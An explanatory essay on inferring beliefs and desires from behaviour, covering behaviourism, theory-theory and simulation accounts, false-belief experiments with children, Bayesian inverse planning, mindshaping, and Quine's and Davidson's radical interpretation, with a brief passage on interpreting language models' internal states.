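# Interpreting minds from behaviour: folk psychology, radical interpretation and the limits of behavioural evidence

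## What does an interpreter of minds try to find out, and from what evidence?

People explain and predict what others do by crediting them with beliefs, desires and other states of mind. They might say that a driver slows down because she thinks a child may run into the road, or that a colleague goes quiet because he does not want an argument. Nobody observes these states in another person directly, so observers rely on words, gestures and actions, and the circumstances in which they occur. Philosophers call this everyday practice folk psychology, and use "interpretation" more broadly for any attempt to work out what someone thinks, wants or means. Since the middle of the twentieth century, they have argued about how much of a mind an interpreter could recover from behaviour alone, and whether there is always a right answer. Brain science and, more recently, computer programs that produce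 fluent language have also made this a practical question, because researchers can inspect the inside of a brain or a program but find it hard to interpret what they see.

An observer can infer from an act that the person has some belief and some desire which together make it sensible, but many such pairs would fit. Suppose a woman takes an umbrella from the stand as she leaves her house. To infer that she expects rain, an observer must assume that she wants to stay dry. If she wants to return the umbrella to the neighbour who lent it, she may have no opinion about the weather. Likewise, to infer that she wants to stay dry, the observer must assume that she expects rain. If she expects a hot, cloudless day, the same act suggests that she wants shade.

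### Attitudes, contents and degrees

Believing that it will rain and wanting it to rain are propositional attitudes, which are mental states about something that can be true or false. An attitude's content is what it represents about the world, here that it will rain. The woman might believe, hope or fear that it will rain, or suppose it for the sake of argument, and the content would be the same. An interpreter has to identify both the attitude and its content. As Chalmers (2025) points out in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, believing that a war or an earthquake has happened is very different from having one as a goal. He also distinguishes attitudes that are active at a given moment from those that are not. The woman believes that Paris is the capital of France even while she is asleep, whereas her judgement that the clouds look dark is active now.

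Contents are hard to infer from a scene. Roderick Chisholm, in *Perceiving* (1957), took up the philosopher Franz Brentano's idea that mental states can be about things that do not exist. Diogenes could look for an honest man even if there were none, but he could not sit in a tub unless there was a tub. So an observer could know everything about the weather without knowing what the woman believes about it. A person can also believe something of an object under one description but not under another. Most people knew in 1944 that Eisenhower was in command, but nobody knew then that the man who would succeed Truman as president was in command, though Eisenhower was that man. In the same way, the woman may believe that the umbrella in her hand is her own without believing that the umbrella her neighbour lost is her own, though they are the same umbrella.

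Beliefs and desires also come in degrees. Credence measures how strongly someone believes a proposition, on a scale from 0 to 1. Someone with a credence of 0.25 in rain thinks there is a one in four chance of it. Utility measures how much someone values an outcome. Chalmers notes that utility has no obvious absolute scale, so utilities may be no more than a systematic record of someone's preferences.

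Numbers make the problem with the umbrella exact. Let *p* be the woman's credence in rain, *L* the loss of utility if she gets wet, and *c* the smaller loss from carrying an umbrella. Assume that the umbrella would keep her perfectly dry and that she weighs each loss by its probability. She then takes it when *pL* is greater than *c*, or *p* is greater than *c/L*. If getting wet is ten times as bad for her as carrying the umbrella, she takes it at any credence above 0.1. If getting wet is only a quarter worse, she needs a credence above 0.8. Someone who thinks rain unlikely but hates getting wet can therefore act exactly like someone who is nearly sure of rain but hardly minds getting wet.

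### Logical behaviourism and the circle

If attitudes show only in what people do, talk about attitudes may just be a shorter way of talking about what people do. Logical behaviourists held that every statement about a mental state has the same meaning as some statement about dispositions to behave. A disposition is a tendency that may never show itself, as a glass is brittle even if nobody drops it. Rudolf Carnap and Carl Hempel proposed the view as part of their effort to tie scientific language to observation. In Hempel's example, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Behaviorism* reproduces, "Paul has a toothache" is short for a list of statements, such as that Paul weeps and makes certain gestures, and that he answers "I have a toothache" when someone asks what is the matter. The view is attractive because nothing on the list is private, which makes it clear how one person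 can know that another has a toothache and how a child could learn the word.

Gilbert Ryle's *The Concept of Mind* (1949) usually appears under the same heading, though the label fits him badly. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gilbert Ryle*, he thought that an open-ended list of things Jones says, does, infers and imagines would bear out the claim that Jones believes the earth is round. Such a list cannot serve as a translation of the claim, and imagining is not outward behaviour.

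In 1957, Chisholm and Peter Geach each published the objection that did most damage to the stricter programme. It applies the umbrella problem to behaviourist definitions of mental states. Suppose someone defines "believes that it will rain" as "is disposed to take an umbrella". In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Functionalism* (2004), Gene believes that it will rain but leaves his raincoat and umbrella at home because he enjoys singing in the rain. The natural fix is to say that someone who believes it will rain is disposed to take an umbrella *if he wants to stay dry*. But the definition of the belief now mentions a desire, which the behaviourist must also define. The obvious definition is that a person who wants to stay dry is disposed to take an umbrella if he believes that it will rain, which makes the two definitions circular. Gilbert Harman, in a passage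 that Bealer quotes, concluded that even in theory nobody can specify the relevant dispositions in purely behavioural terms without this circularity.

To check whether the umbrella was just a badly chosen example, Chisholm tried the programme on expectation, the attitude he thought most favourable to it. On the definition he tested, to expect an event is to be in a bodily state that the event would fulfil or its absence would disrupt. Fulfilment is something like reinforcement, and disruption is something like shock. Suppose Jones expects to meet his aunt at the railway station within twenty-five minutes. If he meets her but takes her for somebody else, no fulfilment follows, so the definition has to require that he recognise her, and recognising is a mental state. If he recognises her but thinks he is at the bus terminal, he may be startled to find her there, so the definition must also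 mention where he believes he is. If he is not much concerned about her, or has something more pressing on his mind, he may feel nothing either way, so the definition must include what he is looking for and what else he wants.

R. B. Braithwaite's definition of belief also failed. He suggested that a person believes a proposition if they act in a way that would tend to satisfy their "springs of action" if the proposition were true. Chisholm replied that some people have correctly believed that the water below Niagara Falls is deep, have wished to survive the drop, and have gone over in ways that did not satisfy that wish. The definition also relies on desires, which Braithwaite calls "springs of action".

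These failures do not prove that behavioural definition is impossible, and Chisholm did not claim they did. He allowed that it might work for the simple expectancies of infants and animals, and that someone might yet extend it to belief. In 1972 David Lewis showed how to avoid the circle while keeping much of the original idea, by defining a whole set of mental states together. One writes down the common generalisations about how the states interact with each other, with what happens to the person and with what the person does, and replaces each mental word with a variable. Someone has the mental states if there are states in him that interact in the way described. No definition then relies on an undefined mental word, but the definitions do refer to states inside the person, which the behaviourists had hoped to avoid.

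The objection does establish that attitudes do not show in behaviour one at a time. A belief leads to action only in combination with desires and other beliefs, so evidence from action bears on the whole group. This view is called holism about the attitudes. An interpreter who thinks the woman expects rain can keep that view after seeing her leave without an umbrella, since she may like the rain or think there is an umbrella in the car. W. V. Quine made the same point about physics, where a failed prediction refutes a body of theory together with assumptions about the instruments, and the physicist has some choice about which part to revise. The evidence still has value in both cases. If the woman likes the rain, we would not expect her to run for the bus shelter when it starts, so an interpreter who keeps watching can rule out many such explanations.

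### Movements and actions

Describing someone as taking an umbrella, signing a cheque or posting a letter already involves some interpretation. When someone signs a cheque to pay a bill, the physical movement is a set of muscle contractions that drag a pen across paper. Calling it paying a bill also attributes to the person a purpose and some grasp of what a cheque is. Without that purpose, the same movement might be a forger practising or an actor performing on stage. The person could also have paid the bill through different movements, by using cash. D. W. Hamlyn, quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, argued in 1953 that there are no fixed criteria for which series of movements make up posting a letter, and that people learn to count a varying range of movements as good enough.

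The interpreter therefore has to choose what kind of record to start from. A record that reads "she paid the bill" or "she took the umbrella in case of rain" is rich evidence, but whoever wrote it had already ascribed some of the beliefs and desires the interpreter is trying to find. A record of limb positions and sounds presupposes no beliefs or desires, but is very hard to use. Byrne's *Interpretivism* insists on this second kind of record when the aim is to explain attitudes from the ground up. An imagined perfect interpreter may know about sweating, blinking and reddening ears, but not about actions under descriptions that mention their purposes. By that standard, even Donald Davidson, who wanted to interpret speakers from scratch, assumed some knowledge of attitudes at the start. His interpreter can tell which sentences a speaker holds true before knowing what they mean, and holding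 a sentence true is itself an attitude.

### Finding out and making true

How an interpreter could discover what the woman believes is a different question from what makes it true that she believes it. The first is about evidence and method, and the second is about what belief consists in. Similarly, people use a thermometer to find out how hot a gas is, but the average energy of motion of its molecules makes it that hot. Lewis, who posed the problem of interpreting an imaginary man called Karl, said plainly that he was asking the second kind of question. His question about Karl's beliefs, in words that Byrne quotes, was "how do the facts determine these facts?", not how anyone could find them out.

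Logical behaviourists gave both questions the same answer, because they held that a statement means no more than the observations that would test it. Interpretivists, among whom Byrne counts Davidson and Daniel Dennett, also connect the two questions, but they do not translate statements about minds into statements about behaviour. They hold that to believe something is to be an agent whom the best interpretation credits with that belief. A philosopher who rejects both positions can hold that the woman has a definite belief that no interpreter, however patient, would ever discover.

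The same division separates underdetermination from indeterminacy, which are easy to confuse. An interpretation is underdetermined when the evidence fits several answers, though one of them may be uniquely true. Somebody who glimpsed the woman through a window cannot tell whether she feared rain or was returning a loan, but there is a truth about it, and following her to the neighbour's door might reveal it. An interpretation is indeterminate when several answers fit *all* the facts, so that none is uniquely true. Perhaps nothing about the woman makes her credence in rain 0.31 rather than 0.32, in which case more observation would not settle the figure.

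Quine claimed that translation between languages is indeterminate, and the linguist Noam Chomsky objected that Quine had found only ordinary underdetermination. Every scientific theory goes beyond its evidence, Chomsky argued, and nobody infers from this that there are no facts about trees and tables. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* reconstructs Quine's answer as the claim that translation is underdetermined twice over. Even after we choose a complete theory of nature, which settles the facts about trees, rival translations remain possible. Since Quine held that physical facts fix whatever facts there are, he concluded that there is no further fact about which translation is correct. The argument depends heavily on that premise, and on his view that the only physical facts relevant to meaning are facts about how speakers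 are disposed to behave. Someone who thinks that events in the brain also help to fix what a speaker means can accept that all the rival translations fit the behaviour and still hold that there is a fact about which one is correct.

### Behaviour, physics and computation

Much therefore depends on which facts the interpreter may use. Chalmers distinguishes three bodies of evidence. Davidson's interpreter has behaviour and the surroundings in which it occurs. Lewis's has every physical fact about Karl, including his behaviour and the state of his brain. Chalmers adds a version for computing systems, whose interpreter has the computational facts: the program, the states it passes through as it runs, and whatever in the environment is relevant. Lewis admitted that his version was not a real-life task, because nobody has that much information about a person. People can, however, come close to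 having that much information about a computer program.

An example of such information can be found in a language model, a program that continues text. Software first splits a passage into words and pieces of words, and the model computes how probable each piece in its vocabulary is as the next one. The software picks a piece according to those probabilities, adds it to the passage and runs the computation again, repeating this until it has produced a sentence or an essay. The computation is arithmetic that uses a very large set of numbers called weights. Training sets the weights by adjusting them in small steps to improve the model's output, and in ordinary use they then stay the same from one conversation to the next. Activations are the numbers the model computes along the way for a particular input, so they change with the input. Chalmers suggests that weights and activations roughly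 match the two kinds of attitude described earlier, so that any standing beliefs a network has would lie in its weights and any passing judgements in its activations.

Suppose someone types that the sky is black and that she is about to go out, and the program advises her to take an umbrella. An interpreter confined to behaviour has only that advice and the program's replies to other inputs. An interpreter with the computational facts also has all the weights and every activation that led to the advice. That interpreter can also change one word of the input and run the program again from exactly the same starting point, whereas nobody can return the woman to an earlier state and change only the sky. Chalmers regards this as only a head start, since the weights and activations aren't labelled with attitudes such as "belief that it will rain", and there are not yet any broad and reliable techniques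 for inferring attitudes from them.

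## How do people work out what others believe and want?

Someone who sees a woman leave her house with an umbrella will usually assume immediately that she expects rain, though many other combinations of belief and desire could explain what she did. People make guesses like this all day, and they are right often enough to drive in traffic and arrange to meet for lunch. Psychologists call this ability mindreading or "theory of mind", and they disagree about how it works.

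### A theory of other people, or a model of them

Two accounts have dominated the debate since the 1980s. Theory-theorists hold that people know a set of generalisations about how minds work and apply them to each case. Simulation theorists hold that people use their own minds as a model of other people's. Stephen Stich and Shaun Nichols compared these to two ways of predicting how an aeroplane will behave in certain weather. One can work it out from the plane's specifications and the laws of aerodynamics, or build a model and see what it does.

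The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Folk Psychology as Mental Simulation* (1997) gives examples of the generalisations theory-theorists have in mind. One is that, other things being equal, a person who wants an outcome and believes an action will bring it about will decide to do it. Another is that a person with working eyes who looks at an object in good conditions will see it. Most people could not recite these rules, just as most could not recite the grammar of their language. Theory-theorists disagree about where this knowledge comes from. Alison Gopnik and Henry Wellman think children build the theory as scientists do, by testing and revising hypotheses, while Alan Leslie and Peter Carruthers think much of it is innate.

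Robert Gordon and Jane Heal each published a simulation account in 1986, and Alvin Goldman became an influential defender. A chess player who wants to predict her opponent's next move can imagine having the opponent's beliefs and desires. She uses her own decision-making to choose a move from that position, without acting on it, and expects the opponent to choose the same one. Simulation theorists think this explanation is simpler because people can already make decisions, so they don't need a separate law about how decisions come out.

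Goldman and Gordon disagree about what happens after the simulation has run. Goldman thinks the player introspects to identify what sort of state she has produced in herself, then attributes that state to the opponent. Gordon thinks she doesn't need to introspect. Suppose Tom believes that Fido is a dog and that all dogs enjoy watching television. To find out whether Tom believes that Fido enjoys watching television, we imagine being Tom and ask whether Fido enjoys it. Carruthers objects that this works for belief at best, because it is hard to see what question about the world we could ask to find out what Tom wants, intends or fears.

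The two accounts predict different mistakes. If people simulate, they have to make an effort to keep their own beliefs and preferences out of the simulation, so they should often attribute their own knowledge and desires to others. For example, a voter who finds one candidate obviously better will expect an acquaintance to agree, unless she adjusts for what she knows of his tastes and opinions. If people rely on a theory, they should go wrong wherever their generalisations are false or missing, even when they would have reacted just as the other person did.

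People make self-centred mistakes about other minds. In the "curse of knowledge", for instance, they assume that others share their knowledge. Simulation theorists count these mistakes in their favour, but the evidence is weaker than it looks, because people who relied on a theory would make the same mistakes if it included the rough rule that other people mostly know what everyone knows.

Huntington's disease damages, among other things, a brain mechanism that is active both when people feel disgust and when they see it on someone's face. Patients have difficulty both feeling disgust and recognising it in faces, though they can still see well and know what disgust is. We would expect this if recognising the expression depends on reproducing the feeling. But patients can attribute disgust normally from visual evidence other than faces, so they must have another way to recognise it. Luca Barlassina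 concluded that attributing disgust involves both simulation and theory.

Daniel Dennett doubted that simulation is a separate method from using a theory. If someone pretends to be a suspension bridge and wonders what she will do when the wind blows, her answer depends on what she knows about physics. Dennett asked why pretending to have another person's beliefs should be any different. Heal and Goldman replied that she is built like other people, unlike a bridge, so her own thinking can take the place of a theory. Frank Jackson argued that she must then be assuming that people are alike, which is itself a piece of theory. The reply to Jackson is that simulation only requires people to be alike, and she doesn't have to know or assume that they are.

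Heal holds that each method suits a different kind of prediction. If a man wants sushi and believes he can order it by phone, we need only imagine having that desire and belief, and reason from them, to predict that he will call the restaurant. To predict how a drug will affect his state of mind, we need to know what the drug does, because no reasoning leads from swallowing a pill to feeling anxious. Most researchers now accept some mixture of this kind, but the evidence does not establish how much of everyday mindreading each method accounts for.

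### Children and false beliefs

If a person's beliefs are true, an observer can often predict her actions without thinking about her beliefs. Someone who wants her keys goes to where the keys are. Her belief leads to a different prediction from the facts only when she is mistaken, which is why psychologists test for an understanding of false belief. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, researchers who study children took up the subject after David Premack and Guy Woodruff asked in 1978 whether chimpanzees have a theory of mind.

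Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner published the standard test in 1983. According to their abstract, which PsychTable's *Theory of Mind* reproduces, they acted out two short stories for children aged three to nine. In each story, a character puts an object somewhere and leaves, and somebody moves it while he is away. The experimenters then asked the children where he would look for it when he came back. None of the three- to four-year-olds pointed to the original place in both stories, but 57% of the four- to six-year-olds and 86% of the six- to nine-year-olds did.

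Simon Baron-Cohen, Alan Leslie and Uta Frith tested children with a simpler version of the story in 1985. A doll called Sally puts a marble in her basket and leaves, and another doll, Anne, moves it to a box. At least 85% of the typically developing children, and of the children with Down's syndrome, said that Sally would look in the basket. Only 4 of the 20 autistic children did, and the other 16 pointed to where the marble really was. All the children could name the dolls and say where the marble had been at the start and where it was now, so those who failed had not lost track of the story. Baron-Cohen and his colleagues concluded that most of the autistic children had trouble representing beliefs in particular.

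Researchers soon found versions of the task that younger children did better on, which suggested that the original wording or staging might have hidden what three-year-olds can do. To test this, Wellman and two colleagues pooled 178 studies in 2001. Some changes to the task did help, but across countries and versions, children went from doing worse than chance to doing better during the preschool years. The youngest children do worse than chance because they consistently choose the place where the object is, whereas a child who had no idea where Sally would look would guess and be right about half the time.

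Theory-theorists expect that answer from a child who has not yet worked out that people can misrepresent the world. But a child who simulates Sally and cannot yet keep what the child knows out of the simulation would give the same answer. The age at which children pass the test therefore doesn't show which account is right.

In 2005, Kristine Onishi and Renée Baillargeon reported that 15-month-old infants already respond to false beliefs. In their nonverbal test, infants watched an actor hide a toy in a green box, then saw the toy slide into a yellow one. Some infants saw the actor notice this, and others saw her miss it. She then reached into one of the boxes. Infants tend to look longer at events they do not expect. When the actor had seen the toy move, they looked longer if she reached into the green box. When she had not, they looked longer if she reached into the yellow box, where the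 toy was. Onishi and Baillargeon concluded that the infants expected her to act on her belief.

Other psychologists thought that simpler explanations would do. Infants might associate the actor with the toy and the box they last saw her with, and look longer when that combination changes. Goldman and Lucy Jordan suggested that infants imagine the scene from the actor's position without judging that she believes anything. To pass the spoken test, children would then also need to judge what she believes and have the self-control to hold back their own knowledge, and both abilities take about another three years to develop.

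Most attempts to repeat the early findings have tested a related method, anticipatory looking, in which researchers record where toddlers look *before* an actor moves. Victoria Southgate, Atsushi Senju and Gergely Csibra reported in 2007 that 25-month-olds look towards the place where a mistaken actor will search. In *The robustness and generalizability of findings on spontaneous false belief sensitivity* (2018), Schuwerk, Priewasser and colleagues twice failed to reproduce this result, first with 48 children and then with 78. Doerrenberg, Rakoczy and Liszkowski (2018) gave 66 two-year-olds four kinds of wordless test and could not reproduce the earlier results for anticipatory looking or for a task in which children interact with an adult.

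Southgate and Csibra then joined three other researchers in trying to replicate their own study. *A two-lab direct replication attempt of Southgate, Senju and Csibra (2007)* (Kampis, Kármán and colleagues, 2021) reports that they showed the original films to 160 toddlers in two laboratories. Only about half the children looked to where the actor was about to reach, even when they could predict this without considering what she believed. This failure is hard to interpret, because if toddlers do not anticipate the action in the easy case, their gaze cannot show whether they understand the difficult one.

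The largest test so far came from ManyBabies, a consortium of infant laboratories. In *Action anticipation based on an agent's epistemic state in toddlers and adults*, Schuwerk, Kampis and colleagues tested whether where people look in anticipation of an agent's action depends on whether the agent knows something. Baillargeon helped to plan the study. The 703 adults distinguished knowledge from ignorance, which is a simpler matter than false belief. The 521 toddlers, aged 18 to 27 months, did not distinguish them in the way the researchers had predicted, although toddlers in pilot studies had anticipated actions aimed at a simple goal. Either children of that age don't keep track of who knows what, or they do and this method doesn't detect it.

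Bigger samples may not resolve this. *What 5000 babies can tell us about developing minds* (McMillan, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2026) reviews ten years of the consortium's work and notes that three of its first four projects gave null results or the opposite of what researchers had predicted. Infants might look longer because of surprise, interest, confusion or preference, and testing more of them does not show which. The same doubt applies to Onishi and Baillargeon's result, though none of the replications of anticipatory looking tested it directly. The change around the age of four is well established, but whether infants understand anything about belief before then is an open question.

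### Working backwards from a plan

Neither theory nor simulation explains how an observer chooses among all the beliefs and desires that fit an act. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, proposed that observers reason backwards from a plan. A planner starts with beliefs and desires and works out what to do. The observer assumes that the other person is a fairly good planner, sees what she does, and works out which beliefs and desires would probably have led to it. The rule for doing this is Bayes' rule, which tells a reasoner how to revise probabilities in the light of evidence:

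P(belief, desire | action) ∝ P(action | belief, desire) × P(belief, desire)

The last term is the prior, which is how likely the observer thought that pair of belief and desire was before seeing the action. The term before it is the likelihood, which is how probable the action would be if the person had that belief and desire. The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". To get probabilities, the observer multiplies the two terms for every pair, then divides each product by the sum of all the products so that the results add up to 1.

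*Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing* (Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a student looking for lunch. Three food trucks, Korean, Lebanese and Mexican, sometimes visit his campus, which has two parking spots. He can see the Korean truck in the near spot from his office door, but a building hides the far spot. He walks past the Korean truck and around the building, sees the Lebanese truck there, and goes back to the Korean one. Most people conclude that he wanted Mexican food and thought the Mexican truck was behind the building, though no Mexican truck appears in the scene.

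A simplified calculation shows how this conclusion follows. It assumes that when the student set out, he was sure either that the Mexican truck was in the far spot or that the Lebanese one was. He could rank the three trucks in six ways, which makes twelve pairs of belief and ranking, and the calculation gives each pair the same prior probability. It also assumes that distance doesn't matter and that at each choice he has a 90% chance of heading for the truck he prefers among those he thinks are there.

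His walk past the Korean truck has a probability of 0.9 if he prefers the truck he expects to find, and 0.1 if he does not. The walk therefore lowers the probability that Korean food is his favourite from 0.33 to 0.07. But the walk alone gives no information about which truck he expected, since wanting and expecting Mexican food explains it exactly as well as wanting and expecting Lebanese food. His return has a probability of 0.9 if he prefers Korean to Lebanese food, and 0.1 otherwise. Multiplying the two probabilities gives a weight for each pair.

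| His ranking, best first | Expected the Mexican truck | Expected the Lebanese truck |
|---|---|---|
| Mexican, Korean, Lebanese | 0.81 | 0.09 |
| Mexican, Lebanese, Korean | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Lebanese, Mexican, Korean | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Lebanese, Korean, Mexican | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| Korean, Mexican, Lebanese | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Korean, Lebanese, Mexican | 0.09 | 0.09 |

The weights add up to 1.72, so the pair in the top left corner has a probability of 0.81/1.72, or about 0.47, up from 0.08. The probability that he expected the Mexican truck, whatever his tastes, has risen from 0.5 to 0.69. The observer has learned about the belief and the desire together, from two moves that each fitted many combinations of the two.

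The observer's conclusion also depends on her priors, so two observers can reason correctly from the same behaviour and still disagree. If she had known that the Mexican truck hardly ever comes and that the student knows this, she might have started with a probability of only 0.1 that he expected it. Seeing the same walk, she would then raise that probability to about 0.2, and she would more likely conclude that he had expected the Lebanese truck.

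The full model, which is more realistic, represents the student's belief as a set of probabilities for which truck, if any, is in the far spot. He updates these according to what he can see from each point on his path. Each truck has a utility for him, and each step slightly reduces his total utility. He usually chooses the action with the highest expected utility but sometimes chooses a worse one, with a probability that depends on how much worse it is.

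Baker and colleagues tested the model on 16 people, who watched short animations of such walks and rated on a seven-point scale how much the student liked each truck and what he had believed at the start. The experiment varied his path, his starting point, the walls and the trucks present. In a second experiment, 176 people saw only the walk and had to work out where three food carts stood. They knew that the walker liked Afghan food best, then Burmese, then Colombian, and that the Afghan and Burmese carts might be closed. On one path he looks north, walks far enough to look west, then returns north to eat. Participants overwhelmingly concluded that the Burmese cart was in the north and the Afghan cart in the west, because he would not have passed an open Afghan cart, and would have gone on to look east if he had not found the Afghan cart in the west.

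The researchers compared the full model with three simpler ones. In one, the walker always knows where everything is, and in another, walking takes him no effort. The third leaves out mental states and links movements directly to ratings, so that moving towards a truck counts as a sign of wanting it. The table gives the correlation between each model's predictions and people's average judgements in individual scenes, where 1 is a perfect match.

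| Model | Desires | Beliefs | Cart locations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.91 | 0.78 | 0.91 |
| Walker knows everything | 0.72 | −0.02 | 0.63 |
| Walking is free | 0.75 | 0.10 | 0.46 |
| Movement cues only | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.61 |

The full model did best overall, and its results for cart locations are the most impressive because the researchers had not designed it for that task. For beliefs, however, a model based on movement cues did almost as well. Baker and colleagues reply that the cue model's predictions fall into two clusters with little variation within each, and that they had to refit its weights for each experiment. The full model's success with desires is also coarser than 0.91 suggests. Once the researchers allowed for which of seven general types a scene belonged to, the model's finer predictions about desires had almost no relation to people's ratings. They also left out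 five of the original 78 scenes because the walk made no sense for a rational agent, so the experiment doesn't show how people interpret somebody who behaves oddly.

A good fit also does not show that people carry out this calculation. Baker and colleagues claim only that judgements about beliefs and desires depend on each other as they do in the model. An observer might guess the desires first, use them to work out the beliefs, and never consider all the combinations at once. The fit does not favour theory-theory over simulation either. An observer has to judge how probable a walk would be for a man with given beliefs and desires, and she could do so by applying generalisations about people or by imagining what she would do in his place.

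The assumption that people plan well is safest for simple tasks such as walking to lunch. Psychologists have found many situations in which people depart from the best plan, and Baker and colleagues suggest that these findings seem surprising because everyone expects others to be rational. If so, the model could correctly describe how people interpret each other even when those interpretations are wrong. Whether an interpreter has to assume rationality is a separate question, which Davidson and others answered with a principle of charity.

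### Ascriptions that change people

On all of these accounts, the observer's guesses don't change the other person. Victoria McGeer and Tadeusz Zawidzki think this misses the main purpose of folk psychology. *The complementarity of mindshaping and mindreading* (Peters 2018) describes their view that people ascribe attitudes primarily to mould one another, for example through social norms, so that they can coordinate more easily. McGeer and Zawidzki call this mindshaping. When a mother tells her son that he is a boy who wants to share his toys, she may be wrong about what he wants now and still help to make it true.

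Mindshaping would also make prediction easier. The student's two possible beliefs and six rankings already gave twelve combinations, and a real person could have any number of beliefs and desires. According to Cognition and Culture's *Could mindshaping be the bedrock of human social cognition?*, Zawidzki argues that without shaping, the minds in a group could differ in indefinitely many ways, and working out what anyone thought would take too much computation. If everyone has learned to want similar things and draw similar conclusions, an observer can start with a much narrower prior. For this to explain mindreading, shaping must change minds and not just behaviour. It must also be able to work without mindreading, because otherwise people would already need the ability that shaping is supposed to make possible.

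Zawidzki rejects the view that mindreading evolved through an arms race, in which some animals became better at hiding their mental states and others at uncovering them. *Mindshaping*, in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, describes how he draws instead on evidence that young infants manage with a simple way of interpreting behaviour, as the rational pursuit of goals. The ManyBabies toddlers anticipated goals but did not clearly track knowledge, which is consistent with his account. But if they failed only because the test was unsuitable, the result does not support him.

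An experiment could separate shaping from prediction by varying who hears the ascription. Researchers might pick people at random and tell half of them that a questionnaire shows they care about punctuality, while telling only an observer the same thing about the others. An ascription that merely predicts should be equally accurate for both groups. If those who heard it become more punctual than the others, it has changed them. To show that it changed their minds as well as their public behaviour, the researchers would need to check whether they are also more punctual when nobody is watching and being late has no consequences for them.

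People's reactions to failed ascriptions would also be informative. Suppose a man says he wants to save money and then buys an expensive coat. Someone who only wanted to predict his behaviour would lower her estimate of how much he wants to save. If his friends instead ask him to explain himself, and he makes an excuse or returns the coat, they are treating his desire as something he has to live up to. This would show that ascriptions shape people, which McGeer's critics can accept, but not that shaping comes first. Peters argues that shaping minds and interpreting them depend on each other, since it is usually easier to change what someone thinks if you have some idea of what they already think.

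## How could an interpreter come to understand a wholly unknown language?

Anyone unsure why the student walked past the Korean food truck could have asked him. An interpreter who shares no language with the people she is watching must work out what their words mean before she can use their answers, while still guessing at what they believe and want. In 1960 W. V. Quine imagined the most extreme version of this problem, in which a linguist meets a people no outsider has visited and has no dictionary, interpreter or related language to help her. He called her task radical translation. He did not think anyone faces it in practice, because even in very remote places one can usually find a chain of people who each speak a neighbour's language.

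### Quine's linguist

A rabbit runs past and a local man says "Gavagai". The linguist writes down "Rabbit" as a first guess, but she won't get much further by waiting for him to speak. Suppose his language has sentences that mean "Animal", "White" and "Rabbit". He will volunteer only one of them at a time, so a record of what he volunteers would make it look as if each belonged to a different sort of occasion. To discover that he accepts "Animal" whenever he accepts "Rabbit", she has to ask him about each sentence and see whether he agrees.

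To question a speaker, the interpreter needs to tell his yes from his no, and gestures are a poor guide because they differ between peoples. Suppose he answers some of her questions with "Evet" and others with "Yok" (the Turkish for yes and no). She can repeat his remarks to him and see which answer she gets more often. That answer is probably yes, since people usually agree with what they have just said. She can also reply to his remarks with one word or the other and notice which leaves him calmer. If her later work goes badly, she can swap the two meanings and try again.

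She can now look for what prompts him to agree. If he says no to "Gavagai?" in front of an empty field, and yes a moment later when a rabbit has appeared, the sight of the rabbit prompted the yes. He might agree all day to a sentence meaning that somebody is out tracking a giraffe, whatever is in front of him. Quine defined the stimulus meaning of a sentence, for a given speaker at a given time, as the class of stimulations that would prompt the speaker to assent to it, paired with the class that would prompt dissent. A visual stimulation is a pattern of light reaching the eyes over a short period. Quine used patterns of light rather than rabbits because a convincing fake rabbit would prompt the same answer.

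Even for "Gavagai" and "Rabbit" the match is only approximate. Suppose a fly lives near rabbits and local people can recognise it from some way off. When they see the fly above a movement in the grass, they will say yes to "Gavagai?", but the linguist would not yet say "Rabbit". Quine argued that nothing in their behaviour separates what they learned in learning the word from what they have since learned about rabbits. On his view, then, their behaviour cannot show that the fly is only something they know about rabbits and no part of what "Gavagai" means.

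The linguist does best to begin with what Quine called observation sentences, on which nearly all speakers give the same verdict when they are in the same situation. "Red" is a very good example, "Rabbit" a fairly good one, and "Bachelor" a bad one. Whether the sight of a face prompts someone to say "Bachelor" depends on what he knows about the man, so two people who understand the word equally well will often disagree. Quine thought that stimulus meaning could stand in for meaning for observation sentences. For the rest of the language, the linguist has to divide sentences into words, guess how these correspond to her own words, and check whether the resulting translations make sense. Quine concluded that quite different guesses could fit all the evidence equally well.

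### From translation to truth

Donald Davidson adapted this scenario in "Radical Interpretation" (1973), changing both what the interpreter is trying to produce and what she works from. Quine's linguist produces a manual that pairs foreign sentences with sentences of her own. A person could learn from such a manual that the German "Es regnet" translates the Turkish "Yağmur yağıyor" and still not know that either is about rain. The linguist understands the foreign sentences only because she already understands her own language. Davidson wanted the interpreter to state what she knows by relating the speaker's sentences directly to the world. Gross, in *Davidson, first-person authority, and the evidence for semantics*, separates two questions behind this project: what knowledge would enable someone to understand another person's speech, and what evidence could support that knowledge without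 taking meaning for granted.

Davidson's answer to the question about knowledge was a theory of truth for the speaker's language. For German, such a theory would have this among its consequences:

"Es regnet" is true when spoken by *x* at time *t* if and only if it is raining near *x* at *t*.

Philosophers call this a T-sentence. The words in quotation marks belong to the speaker's language, and the rest belong to the interpreter's. A theory of the right kind has one T-sentence for every sentence the speaker could utter. There is no limit to those sentences, so the theory cannot list all the T-sentences and must derive them from a limited number of axioms about words and ways of combining them. Davidson thought that any learnable language must allow this, because people learn a finite number of words and constructions and then understand sentences they have never heard.

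Ludwig (2011), in *Donald Davidson*, gives a theory of six axioms for a small fragment of French. Two of them are that "Marie" refers to Mary and that "Jean" refers to John. Under a third, a sentence made up of a name, "aime" and a second name is true if and only if the first name's referent loves the second's. It follows that "Jean aime Marie" is true if and only if John loves Mary. Under the axiom for "Ce n'est pas le cas que", a sentence that begins with those words is true if and only if the rest of it is not, so "Ce n'est pas le cas que Jean aime Marie" is true if and only if it is not the case that John loves Mary. The derivation does not assign an object to "aime" as its meaning. Davidson had argued that such objects do not help explain meaning, because someone who lists Theaetetus and the property of flying still needs a rule for combining the words to explain what "Theaetetus flies"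 means.

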